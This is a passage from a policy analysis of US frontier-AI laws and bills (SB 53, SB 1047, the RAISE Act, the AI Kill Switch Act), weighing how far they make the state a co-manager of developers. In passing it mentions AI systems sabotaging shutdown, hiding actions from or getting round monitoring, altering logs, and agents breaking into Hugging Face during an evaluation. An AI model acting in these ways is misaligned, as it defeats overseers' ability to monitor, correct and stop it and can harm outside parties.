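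The company therefore makes each decision, and the state learns something about it, often afterwards. On the scale, the transparency and incident reports count as disclosure, and the safety framework counts as required planning.

The disclosure statement that large developers must file in New York and Illinois is closer to a permit, but it covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts, so it contains nothing about the model for an official to approve or reject.

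### What SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have added

Larkspur would have had less freedom under SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down.

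The developer had more duties before it released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. It had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of cyberattack. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm.

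This ban would have changed who made the final decision. Under SB 53, Larkspur decides whether the model is ready, using its own thresholds and safeguards. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that the remaining risk was unreasonable and asked a court for an injunction. To decide whether Larkspur had taken reasonable care, the judge could have compared its safety protocol with those of companies that built similarly powerful models. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $200 million, the first penalty could have been up to $20 million.

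SB 1047 therefore belongs with performance standards, though its standard was vague. It did not require any official's approval before release, and a developer had up to 30 days after release to send the Attorney General its first statement of compliance. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but the board would have approved regulations, such as changes to the computing threshold, not models.

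Critics often called the shutdown capability a "kill switch". *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership*, from the internet trade association NetChoice, warned that a regulator could shut down a model on a whim and leave nothing for businesses that had built products on it. The final text gave no regulator that power. The developer would have controlled the shutdown capability and written the conditions for using it, and the state would have needed a court order to force a shutdown. NetChoice also feared that competitors could shut down open-source developers' work, but the shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. NetChoice's complaint about hypothetical risks was stronger, because a court might have had to decide whether a danger was unreasonable before anyone had suffered harm.

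New York's legislature revived the release ban in a bill it passed in June 2025. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) imposed no duties before training and no shutdown requirement. But it barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban also covered a company's own use of a model, except to develop or evaluate it. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction, or fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Like SB 1047, the bill combined required planning with a performance standard.

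Governor Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in a memorandum she issued when she signed the bill (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her complaint was about vagueness, which is compatible with believing that the state should judge whether a release is safe. The amendments nevertheless removed the ban, and the version now published by the New York State Senate replaces it with California's safety-framework duty.

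The original text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, and Hochul signed the amendments 98 days after signing the bill. New York's release ban may therefore have technically been in force for about a week in March 2026.

### Federal action in 2026

In 2026, the federal government's actions and proposals went further than the states'. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. According to the newsletter AI Central, participation is voluntary and companies keep full control over what they build and when they release it. An earlier draft reportedly included 90-day reviews, but the White House shelved it in May after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it.

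The order imposes less than SB 53's mandatory reports do, because a company can refuse. Refusing may be harder in practice for a company that sells to the government or depends on its goodwill. A 30-day review before release would also give officials time to raise objections while the company can still act on them, which California's officials do not have.

That same month, the Commerce Department used a stronger power, export controls, against Anthropic's newest models. Under export controls, a company generally needs a licence from the department before it can send a controlled item abroad. This is a form of prior approval, but Congress designed it for exports, not for the release of software to the American public. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, later said that the department had awkwardly used an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public for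 a time because of their hacking abilities, the Hungarian news site Mandiner reported. Ramzanali and Lenhart described the episode as a suspension of access, so the accounts differ on how far the release had already gone. In both accounts, federal officials stopped a company from offering a model, which no official can do under SB 53.

Congressman Ted Lieu wants to give the government an explicit power to intervene. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, he and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). SB 1047 had a similar requirement, but Lieu's bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company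 to do so, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains how an order would work. Before issuing one, the secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. Both thresholds are far below those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The order would have to be proportionate, so the company might only have to restrict access or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could check compliance through audits and on-site inspections.

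If this bill covered Larkspur's log-altering model, the recall power described earlier would give the government a real share in one management decision, whether to keep the model running. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

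The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. A covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and a covered system must be one the company offers to others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that used an unreleased model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also doubts that officials could act fast enough. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use the bill to deal with a cyber intrusion. His doubt applies less to a system that keeps misbehaving for days while its developer refuses to switch it off.

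A critic of government control might still accept one argument for the bill. The government has already shown it can hold back a model using a law written for another purpose. A statute that lists the triggers for intervention and requires a proportionate response would at least give a company grounds to object.

Not all company leaders want to keep the government out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that his company wanted the government more involved in overseeing AI development, according to Mandiner.

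### What literal co-management would look like

A government becomes a co-manager in the ordinary sense when it owns part of a company or sits on its board. Thierer argues against such arrangements in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization, and uses "soft" nationalization for equity stakes and "partnerships" in which companies share profits with the government.

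Both ideas had supporters in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own 50 percent of the large AI companies. Thierer also cites news reports that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. Such talks may not lead to a purchase, and a profit-sharing agreement need not give the government any voting rights.

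Thierer's case against government ownership of AI resembles Hayek's argument about knowledge. Competing firms try different ideas, and the results show which ones work. If governments co-owned AI systems, officials would decide politically which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop, before competition could show which were best. Thierer thinks this would also endanger free speech, because governments would gain control over technologies that people use to communicate.

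Ownership would also create a conflict of interest. A government with shares in Larkspur would profit from an early release while its own agencies were investigating whether the model was safe. It might also go easier on Larkspur than on a rival it had no stake in. Supporters of public ownership can answer that AI may produce enormous wealth and that the public should receive some of it. Thierer suggests broad-based taxes, which could raise money without putting officials inside the companies.

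The United States has tried something close to co-management before. In 1918, during the First World War, the federal government took control of the country's telephone network and put the Post Office in charge. Executives at AT&T, the dominant telephone company, still ran daily operations, but the Postmaster General had authority over them and the rates customers paid. The arrangement lasted about a year.

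At Larkspur, a comparable arrangement might put a government appointee on the board. The appointee could ask to see the full test results, vote against the release date and help replace the chief executive. If the government held half the shares with ordinary voting rights, it could also block any shareholder resolution that needed a majority. SB 53, the final RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 give state officials none of these powers.

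Thierer himself treats regulation as an alternative to nationalization, since he recommends "generally applicable regulations" as a more sensible response to concerns about AI. He probably wouldn't count SB 53 among these, because it applies only to AI developers. But his argument shows that someone can oppose both government ownership and AI-specific regulation without equating them.

### Influence without a veto

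The critics' best reply is that officials can affect a decision without having the power to veto it. Managers may choose differently if they know they will have to explain a choice in public, and the legislature can decide which choices they have to explain.

SB 53 supports this reply in places. A company's framework has to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. Larkspur would struggle to comply if its sales team picked a release date and its safety team wrote the report afterwards. In effect, the legislature requires Larkspur to consider safety when deciding whether to release a model, but leaves the decision to the company.

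The duty to justify changes can have a similar effect. Managers who want to drop the biology filter must publish their reasons where rivals, reporters and the Attorney General can read them. No official orders them to keep the filter, but some managers who would otherwise have dropped it as useless will keep it because removing it would look reckless.

Lawmakers wanted some influence of this kind. The California legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that policymakers can "align incentives" to protect consumers. The law firm Wiley says in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the purpose of New York's act is "to shape AI safety protocols through transparency and safety requirements". Defenders who say that such laws merely inform the public therefore understate the laws' purpose.

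Thierer told Reason that regulation can produce a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and then stop competing to do better. He was discussing Lieu's bill, which would impose the same shutdown duty on every covered company. The problem should be smaller under SB 53 because the act sets no minimum level of safety, although requiring companies' frameworks to cover the same ten topics might still make them more alike.

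Critics can cite environmental law as a precedent to show that a duty to explain can change what gets built. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. It does not require agencies to choose the least harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court said the act prohibits uninformed decisions, not unwise ones. Agencies have still delayed, altered and abandoned projects because of it.

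Much of the environmental act's force, however, comes from lawsuits. Opponents of a pipeline can ask a court to halt it until the agency has done a better study. SB 53 gives a model's opponents no comparable right to sue over a weak risk assessment, and a company can release the model without waiting for anyone to accept the report. SB 53's influence should therefore be milder and depend more on how much a company cares about its reputation.

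The critics are right that a disclosure law can change what managers decide, but customers, insurers and journalists can also do this without being considered co-managers. Larkspur could publish a framework with lax thresholds, state honestly that it plans to release a model with dangerous capabilities, and then release it. It would risk its reputation and, if someone were hurt, a lawsuit under ordinary liability law, but SB 53 sets no penalty for the decision to release the model.

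Larkspur has less freedom once it has promised a safeguard. Most fines in SB 53 are for what a company said or failed to say, such as a misleading claim or a missing report. But if Larkspur releases the model without the filter its framework requires, the Attorney General can seek a fine for the release itself, even if Larkspur has been completely open about it.

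## Does enforcing a company's own safety plan amount to running the company?

As introduced, the Utah bill required large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a public safety plan. AGORA's copy of SB 53 has the same verbs in the same order. Requiring a company to comply with its plan goes beyond disclosure, unlike requiring it to write and publish one.

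The requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks is the best textual support for the co-management objection, and people who call these laws transparency measures tend to pass over it. The legislative counsel's digest of SB 53, the official summary printed with the bill, lists duties to write, implement and publish a framework but leaves out "comply with".

HB 286 called for a plan that described "in detail how" a company did ten things, while SB 53 requires a plan that describes how the company "approaches" them. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required "specific detail", but lawmakers removed the phrase. The difference matters most for the use of outside evaluators. A Utah plan had to describe in detail how the developer "uses third parties" to assess its models, which implies that it uses some. In California, a company can probably say that its approach is to use none. HB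 286 was therefore somewhat more prescriptive than the law it borrowed from, although it lacked California's yearly review of the plan.

### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Before 2026, a developer that dropped a safeguard from its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, complained that no law required that companies have safety plans, "that they be reasonable, or that they are followed in practice" (quoted by the Reason Foundation). The language that New York later took from California requires companies to have plans and follow them, but it still doesn't require the plans to be reasonable.

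Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, writes that SB 53 formalizes what some developers already did and avoids "prescriptive mandates". That fairly describes what goes into a framework, but formalizing a safeguard also makes it harder to abandon, because a manager must now amend a public document or break the law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* understates the law when it describes SB 53 as merely "disclosure of intentions", since a company that can be fined for abandoning its intentions has made a commitment.

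California has enforced companies' own policies before. Since 2004, commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians have had to post a privacy policy, and an operator that breaks its posted policy can violate the statute. Few people would say that this makes California a co-manager of those businesses. The comparison is limited because a privacy policy mostly concerns customers' data, while a safety framework also covers research, security and the internal use of unreleased models.

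A critic can reply that a contract binds people who chose to sign it, while here the state requires the company to make commitments and then enforces them. That is a real difference, but the state chooses only the topics, and Larkspur, the fictional developer from the previous section, could promise very little on each.

Critics have a better point about the wording of the penalty clause. It applies when a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", even if the failure is not material or substantial. The earlier draft of SB 53 would have had auditors check, from 2030, whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its protocol. The enacted law's good-faith exception covers statements but not breaches of the framework. If Larkspur promised a ten-day safety review and finished in nine, it would technically be in violation. The fine depends on severity, so the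 Attorney General would have little reason to sue over one day, but a cautious lawyer would still advise Larkspur not to promise ten days.

### The clauses nearest to management

The three clauses that come closest to regulating how executives run a company prescribe processes rather than outcomes such as a maximum level of risk.

The framework must describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure it carries out its own procedures. SB 53 doesn't require a chief safety officer, a board committee or a vote for the safety staff. Larkspur could have its head of research oversee the procedures. The state requires the company to decide who is responsible and write that down, but leaves most of the process to the company.

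Another clause covers the review of risk assessments and safeguards before a model is released. It also applies when the company decides to use a model "extensively internally". This part reaches further into ordinary management than the better-known part about release, because executives normally decide for themselves what software their engineers use. Larkspur must now have a procedure for considering catastrophic risk when it decides whether to use a frontier model this way, but the clause doesn't require it to keep the model from its staff, whatever the review finds.

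The third clause requires the company to send internal whistleblower disclosures to its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. HB 286 had the same rule. The company does not write this procedure. Because the clause itself specifies who inside the company must receive which information and when, it intrudes on corporate structure more directly than the other two.

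The clause may have little practical effect, because the directors don't have to vote on anything or agree with the employee. Corporate law already makes some demands of this kind. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. SB 53 differs by naming one kind of report and setting a timetable. The million-dollar fines don't apply to this clause, which is in the Labor Code with the rules on retaliation.

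### Management-based regulation

Scholars of regulation call rules that make a company plan for a risk "management-based." Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish them from two other kinds of rule by the stage at which government intervenes in a firm's work. A technology-based rule applies when the firm acts, for example by requiring a meat plant to install a certain kind of refrigerator. A performance-based rule applies to the result, such as the amount of bacteria in the meat. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. The plant must work out where contamination could enter, choose limits and controls for those points, and keep records showing that it stayed within the limits.

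Management-based rules suit problems for which performance standards and prescribed technologies work badly. Officials can set a performance standard if they can easily measure the harm, and can prescribe a technology if firms are alike and their methods change slowly. Frontier AI has few firms, but their methods change quickly, and nobody can measure how well a company prevents catastrophes by waiting for one. Management-based rules therefore suit it fairly well.

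Coglianese and Lazer conclude in their 2003 article that this kind of regulation moves decisions from government to private parties, though some of their language sounds like a concession to the critics. The article's subtitle is "Prescribing Private Management to Achieve Public Goals", and they call the government a "meta-manager". They also say that this kind of regulation involves a more complex "intertwining" of the public and private sectors than other kinds do.

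These statements are compatible because they use different baselines. A company that may write its own plan has more freedom than one that must install a device chosen by officials, but less than one with no duty to plan at all. Defenders of SB 53 usually make the first comparison and critics the second, so they can agree on what every clause of the act requires and still disagree about whether it is intrusive.

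SB 53 is also a weak version of this type of regulation. Coglianese and Nash's *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* describes the government directing firms to regulate themselves while keeping the power to oversee whether their internal management is adequate. SB 53 directs firms to regulate themselves but doesn't give the government that power. The table compares it with Illinois's law and with the older programmes that Coglianese and Lazer described in 2003.

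| Programme | Who checks the plan | Must the firm follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| US meat and poultry plants | Inspectors on site continuously; no advance approval | Yes |
| US fish processors | Inspectors about once a year; no advance approval | Yes |
| US plants with hazardous chemicals | Environmental officials, who can inspect without notice | Yes |
| Massachusetts users of toxic chemicals | A state-authorized planner, who must certify it | No |
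| California SB 53 | No routine check; the Attorney General can sue | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | An independent auditor every year | Yes |

Massachusetts has almost the reverse of California's arrangement. An outsider must certify the plan, but the firm doesn't have to carry it out, and the public can't read it. California makes the plan public and binding but sends nobody to check how the company carries it out. Canada went further than either state by requiring fish processors to get government approval of their plans in advance.

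### Evidence from food and chemical plants

Food safety has the longest history of mandatory plans. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) plans. Inspectors had traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does little to detect bacteria.

After the rules, the share of meat samples with salmonella fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria that federal health officials track fell by a combined 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. But Coglianese and Lazer, who report these figures, warn that these before-and-after comparisons don't control for other causes. The department had also set performance standards for salmonella and E. coli alongside the plans, so the planning duty can't be credited with the whole improvement.

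Compliance was poor even with inspectors in every meat and poultry plant. When the department examined 47 of these plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. Inspectors could see whether a plant followed its plan but often lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Two large inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Three years after the rules for fish processors took effect, most processors still had non-compliant plans. During about half of the annual visits to fish plants, the product line under inspection wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

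The evidence on pollution comes from a better research design. Because 14 states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals and others did not, Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, could compare changes at plants under the laws with changes at plants elsewhere. This removes national trends that affected both groups. Plants subject to the laws reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent more than the others, and the difference faded after about six years. The figures come from the plants' own reports and measure pounds released, regardless of how dangerous each chemical is.

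Her comparison group matters because the raw numbers can make a law look more effective than it is. Massachusetts credited its planning act with part of an 87 percent fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many neighbouring states without such a law also did better than the national average. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also uses differences between states, found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes can affect releases. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash are more cautious: they think such strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the main form of environmental protection.

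How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. A factory that studies its solvent use may find that it can buy less, and in one survey about 80 percent of Massachusetts facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, though no law required it. A safeguard that makes a model refuse more questions may only cost its developer money. Researchers can also count pounds of chemicals every year, but those studying SB 53 would have almost no catastrophes to count.

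The pollution studies are nevertheless a problem for the defense that these laws leave a company's conduct alone. Planning duties reduced pollution because managers changed what they did. If SB 53 makes AI safer, it will also do so by changing what managers do.

### How bank examiners judge management

In bank supervision, officials do judge management. Federal examiners read a bank's internal files, question its executives and rate it from 1 (best) to 5 on six subjects, one of which is management. For that rating, they consider whether the directors and executives understand and control the bank's risks. A bad rating can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and delay a merger. In serious cases, regulators can remove an executive or order the bank to change its practices.

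A bank can therefore get into trouble for having a poor plan even if it follows the plan exactly, whereas Larkspur cannot as long as its framework covers the required topics and its statements are honest. No state official rates Larkspur's executives or can dismiss them. New York put its AI office inside the department that also supervises banks, but the RAISE Act contains no equivalent of a management rating.

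Even examiners with these powers don't always get banks to comply. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had identified many of the bank's weaknesses and told it to fix them, but they were slow to compel it to act.

Banks also get federal deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank in return for supervision, so the public has a financial stake in how bankers run their businesses. AI developers have no comparable guarantee, so bank-style supervision of AI would need a different justification, presumably the harm a model could do to outsiders.

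### How much discretion the Attorney General has

The Reason Foundation objected that the RAISE Act gave New York's Attorney General "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". The bill offered no examples, metrics or probability thresholds. Jack Clark of Anthropic also called some of its key definitions overly broad or unclear.

This was a serious criticism of the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, though the Attorney General would still have had to persuade a judge. It has little force against the final act, which dropped the ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk. The foundation's article also misstates the June bill's threshold for critical harm as 100 million people instead of 100.

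Enforcement still involves some discretion, because someone has to decide whether a change to a framework is "material", whether a document is detailed enough to be "compliant", and how severe a violation was. In California and New York, the officials who decide whether to sue are elected politicians, and one of them might choose a company because it is unpopular. A lawsuit can hurt a company through subpoenas and bad publicity even if the fine is trivial.

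California's legislature narrowed this discretion while drafting SB 53. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the act covered. Lawmakers replaced that power with a requirement that the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature each year. The Reason Foundation's wider concern about executive agencies applies more strongly to New York, whose AI office can write rules.

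Coglianese and Lazer point out that inspectors can't enforce vague planning criteria consistently, but very specific criteria take away the flexibility that makes planning rules attractive. A legislature could reduce the Attorney General's discretion further by telling developers exactly which biology test to run and what score requires a filter, but the company would then have less to decide. Critics who want both precise duties and managerial freedom are therefore asking for things that are in tension.

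### The incentive to promise little

Enforcing promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Larkspur could promise not to release a model until its filter blocks 95 percent of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions. If the filter blocks 90 percent and Larkspur releases the model anyway, the Attorney General has an easy case. If Larkspur instead promised "safeguards appropriate to the assessed risk", almost any filter would comply. The company with the more informative framework would therefore face more legal risk.

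Food companies faced a similar temptation to omit hazards from their safety plans. Coglianese and Lazer note that a firm may see little benefit in listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find on their own, especially if fixing it would be expensive. A company is allowed to write its own plan because of its expertise, but it can also use that expertise to decide what to leave out.

SB 53 partly addresses this problem. A company that omitted a required topic entirely would violate the act, and the ban on misleading statements should cover a company that describes its safeguards as strict when it knows they are weak. Customers, journalists and rivals can also compare frameworks and notice when one contains nothing definite. But the act sets no minimum standard for the promises, and without HB 286's phrase "in detail", a California court has less basis for deciding when a framework is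 too vague.

Larkspur could also make the specific promise and drop the 95 percent target later, since nobody has to find its published justification convincing. This weakens the critics' objection, because the company can change any rule it dislikes. People who want strong regulation see this freedom as a loophole.

The route has two limits. Larkspur can't cure a past breach by rewriting the framework later, because the old promise applied when it released the model. Publishing changes promptly would help it show which version was in force. Its justification for a change must also be honest. Larkspur may choose a weaker safeguard for commercial reasons, but if it told the public that the filter was useless when its own tests showed that the filter worked, it could be liable for a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk.

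### What a fine of $1 million can do

The state has less formal leverage over larger developers. The table compares California's maximum fine with four levels of annual revenue. It also shows that ten violations would cost at most $28 million under the steeper scale in New York and Illinois.

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time needed to take in $1 million | Ten violations in New York or Illinois |
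|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | 5.6% |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes | 0.56% |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes | 0.056% |
| $350 billion | 0.0003% | 90 seconds | 0.008% |

The last row shows roughly the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A parent's revenue can make a laboratory count as a large developer, but it doesn't raise the maximum fine.

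Coglianese and Lazer offer a simple model of when penalties change behaviour. Let *M* be what a company gains or loses by carrying out a plan it has already made, and let *P₂* be the penalty it expects for failing to carry it out. It follows that a company which cares only about money will carry out the plan when

*M* + *P₂* > 0.

If the safeguard pays for itself, *M* is positive and no fine is necessary. If it loses money, the expected penalty has to be larger than the loss.

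Suppose the biology filter would cost Larkspur $30 million in engineering and lost sales, so *M* is −$30 million. If Larkspur expects a 50 percent chance of paying the maximum fine for one violation, *P₂* is $0.5 million. That would be enough to persuade Larkspur to keep a safeguard only if the safeguard cost less than $0.5 million. It would take more than 60 such violations to make the filter worthwhile. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, and a court that counted each day or each model separately could reach a much larger total.

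A 50 percent chance of discovery may also be too high an estimate. When companies are willing to plan but not to carry out the expensive parts, Coglianese and Lazer think the regulator needs to see the data behind the plan, have experts who can evaluate it, and be able to check that the company did what it promised. California's Attorney General can demand documents in an investigation but first needs a reason to open one. SB 53 provides no inspectors, so the reason will probably come from a whistleblower, a journalist or an accident. Illinois's auditors should make discovery more likely from 2028.

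These numbers weaken the claim that the state is running the company. If a company can ignore an order by paying a fine equal to 90 seconds' revenue, the state has little of a manager's control over it. The numbers also weaken supporters' case that the fines will discipline the largest laboratories. Most of the pressure will have to come from elsewhere, such as customers who distrust a company that broke its word, or employees who would rather not work for one.

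Private lawsuits under existing law could add far more. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and so caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. If Larkspur skipped its promised filter and someone used the model to make a weapon, the victims' lawyers would surely try this argument. A judge might reject it because the company, not the legislature, had set the standard. The jury could still hear that Larkspur had identified the danger, promised a precaution and released the model without it. Damages for many deaths could be hundreds of times the maximum fine. That risk gives Larkspur's lawyers another reason to keep the 95 percent target out of the framework.

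## How intrusive are the disclosure and reporting duties?

Even a company that keeps every promise in its safety framework has to publish documents, explain what it has cut from them, and send confidential reports to the state. Critics call this invasive because it might expose trade secrets, cost too much, force companies to speak, or help attackers. A law could have one of these problems without having the others.

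Few critics object to all disclosure, so much of the dispute is about how much a company should have to reveal and to whom. For example, Kevin Frazier told a House subcommittee that states should be free to "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts", although he argued that only the national government should regulate the development of frontier models (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025).

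### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. For Larkspur, the fictional developer, the most valuable secrets would probably be its training data, its model weights and the techniques that make its training runs efficient. SB 53 doesn't require it to disclose any of these. The sensitive parts of a safety framework are more likely to be the tests Larkspur uses, the weak points of its safeguards and how it guards its weights.

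Larkspur decides for itself which passages it may redact as trade secrets or as risks to cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may also redact anything another law requires it to withhold. No official reviews these choices before publication, and Larkspur's explanation of a redaction need not reveal what was removed. For example, it might write that it has removed the questions it uses to test its biology filter because people could use them to practise getting past it.

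The company keeps the unredacted version for at least five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). SB 53 does not include that power, although the Attorney General could still seek the documents in an investigation.

*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the law should exempt all confidential information from disclosure instead of making developers justify each redaction. Under such an exemption, a company could leave out a whole safeguard without readers knowing. Under SB 53, readers can see that something was redacted and read the reason. A rival may learn something from where the redaction is, but the company can keep its explanation vague if a fuller one would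 reveal too much.

Even if Larkspur redacts its first framework, competitors could infer from its publication that the company has started its first frontier training run, because its duties begin with that run. Publishing a framework earlier than the law requires would make that inference less reliable.

AB 2013, California's training-data law, comes closer to a developer's secrets. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Unlike SB 53, it has no general trade-secret exception. Elon Musk's xAI sued, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026*, Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general and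 hypothetical to justify blocking the law.

xAI also relied on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Courts do treat trade secrets as property. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. A developer could make a similar argument against a law that forced it to publish its training methods. It would struggle to do so against SB 53, because it may redact the secret.

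### Who reads the confidential reports

The summaries of risk from internal use raise a different problem because they cover models that the company may never sell. Lawmakers made the summaries confidential, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the state still wanted to see them because the most serious risks may emerge well before release, and transparency reports cover only released models. The governor's expert group had also pointed to the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

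California's need-to-know rule limits who in the Office of Emergency Services may read internal-use summaries. The office and the Attorney General may share incident reports and whistleblower reports with other parts of government without the company's consent, although they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not list internal-use summaries among the documents they may share, so these seem meant to stay within the office.

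The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but an exemption there usually allows an agency to withhold a record without requiring it to do so. For the internal-use summaries, the need-to-know rule also restricts staff. If an incident report reaches a federal agency, federal records law applies, which has its own exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information.

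Utah's HB 286 would have given companies weaker protection. The text the Utah Legislature received in January would have let the state's AI office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Under that text, the office "may consider" the risks of sharing them but does not have to. A report could have become a protected record only if the company claimed business confidentiality and gave its reasons. The Libertas Institute mainly criticized what companies would have to publish, but these provisions gave it a better argument that the bill was invasive.

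An internal-use summary can still be revealing. Larkspur might have to tell the state that a model its engineers use every day found ways around its monitoring during a test. Officials would learn this months before any customer heard of the model. They would not receive the model's weights or code, and Larkspur would decide how detailed to make the summary.

### Cost

California's legislative analyses estimate what SB 53 will cost the state but give no figure for companies. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, on eight staff and outside consultants. A separate estimate of $2.5 million is for planning a public computing cluster, which is unrelated to developers' paperwork.

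The analysis addresses the burden on companies only by citing the bill's sponsors, who called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That may be true, but the sponsors had an interest in saying so and gave no estimate of hours or dollars to check.

The state's budget allows a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose Larkspur needed eight people to prepare its reports, and each cost $500,000 a year, about double what the state planned to spend per position. The team would cost $4 million, or 0.2 percent of Larkspur's $2 billion in revenue. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, the same team would cost about 0.8 percent of revenue. The staffing figures are invented, but any fixed workload takes the largest share of revenue at the smallest company that has to do all of it, which is one reason to have a revenue threshold.

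The largest developers were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic wrote that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic cited its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and its system cards. It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. These companies should therefore have relatively little extra to write.

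A company that publishes voluntarily can cut back or stop when the work becomes expensive or the results embarrassing, and a disclosure law takes away that freedom. One reason Anthropic gave for supporting the bill was that, without a law, competition could push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Lawyers will also read a mandatory report more closely than a voluntary one, which takes time and may make the report less candid.

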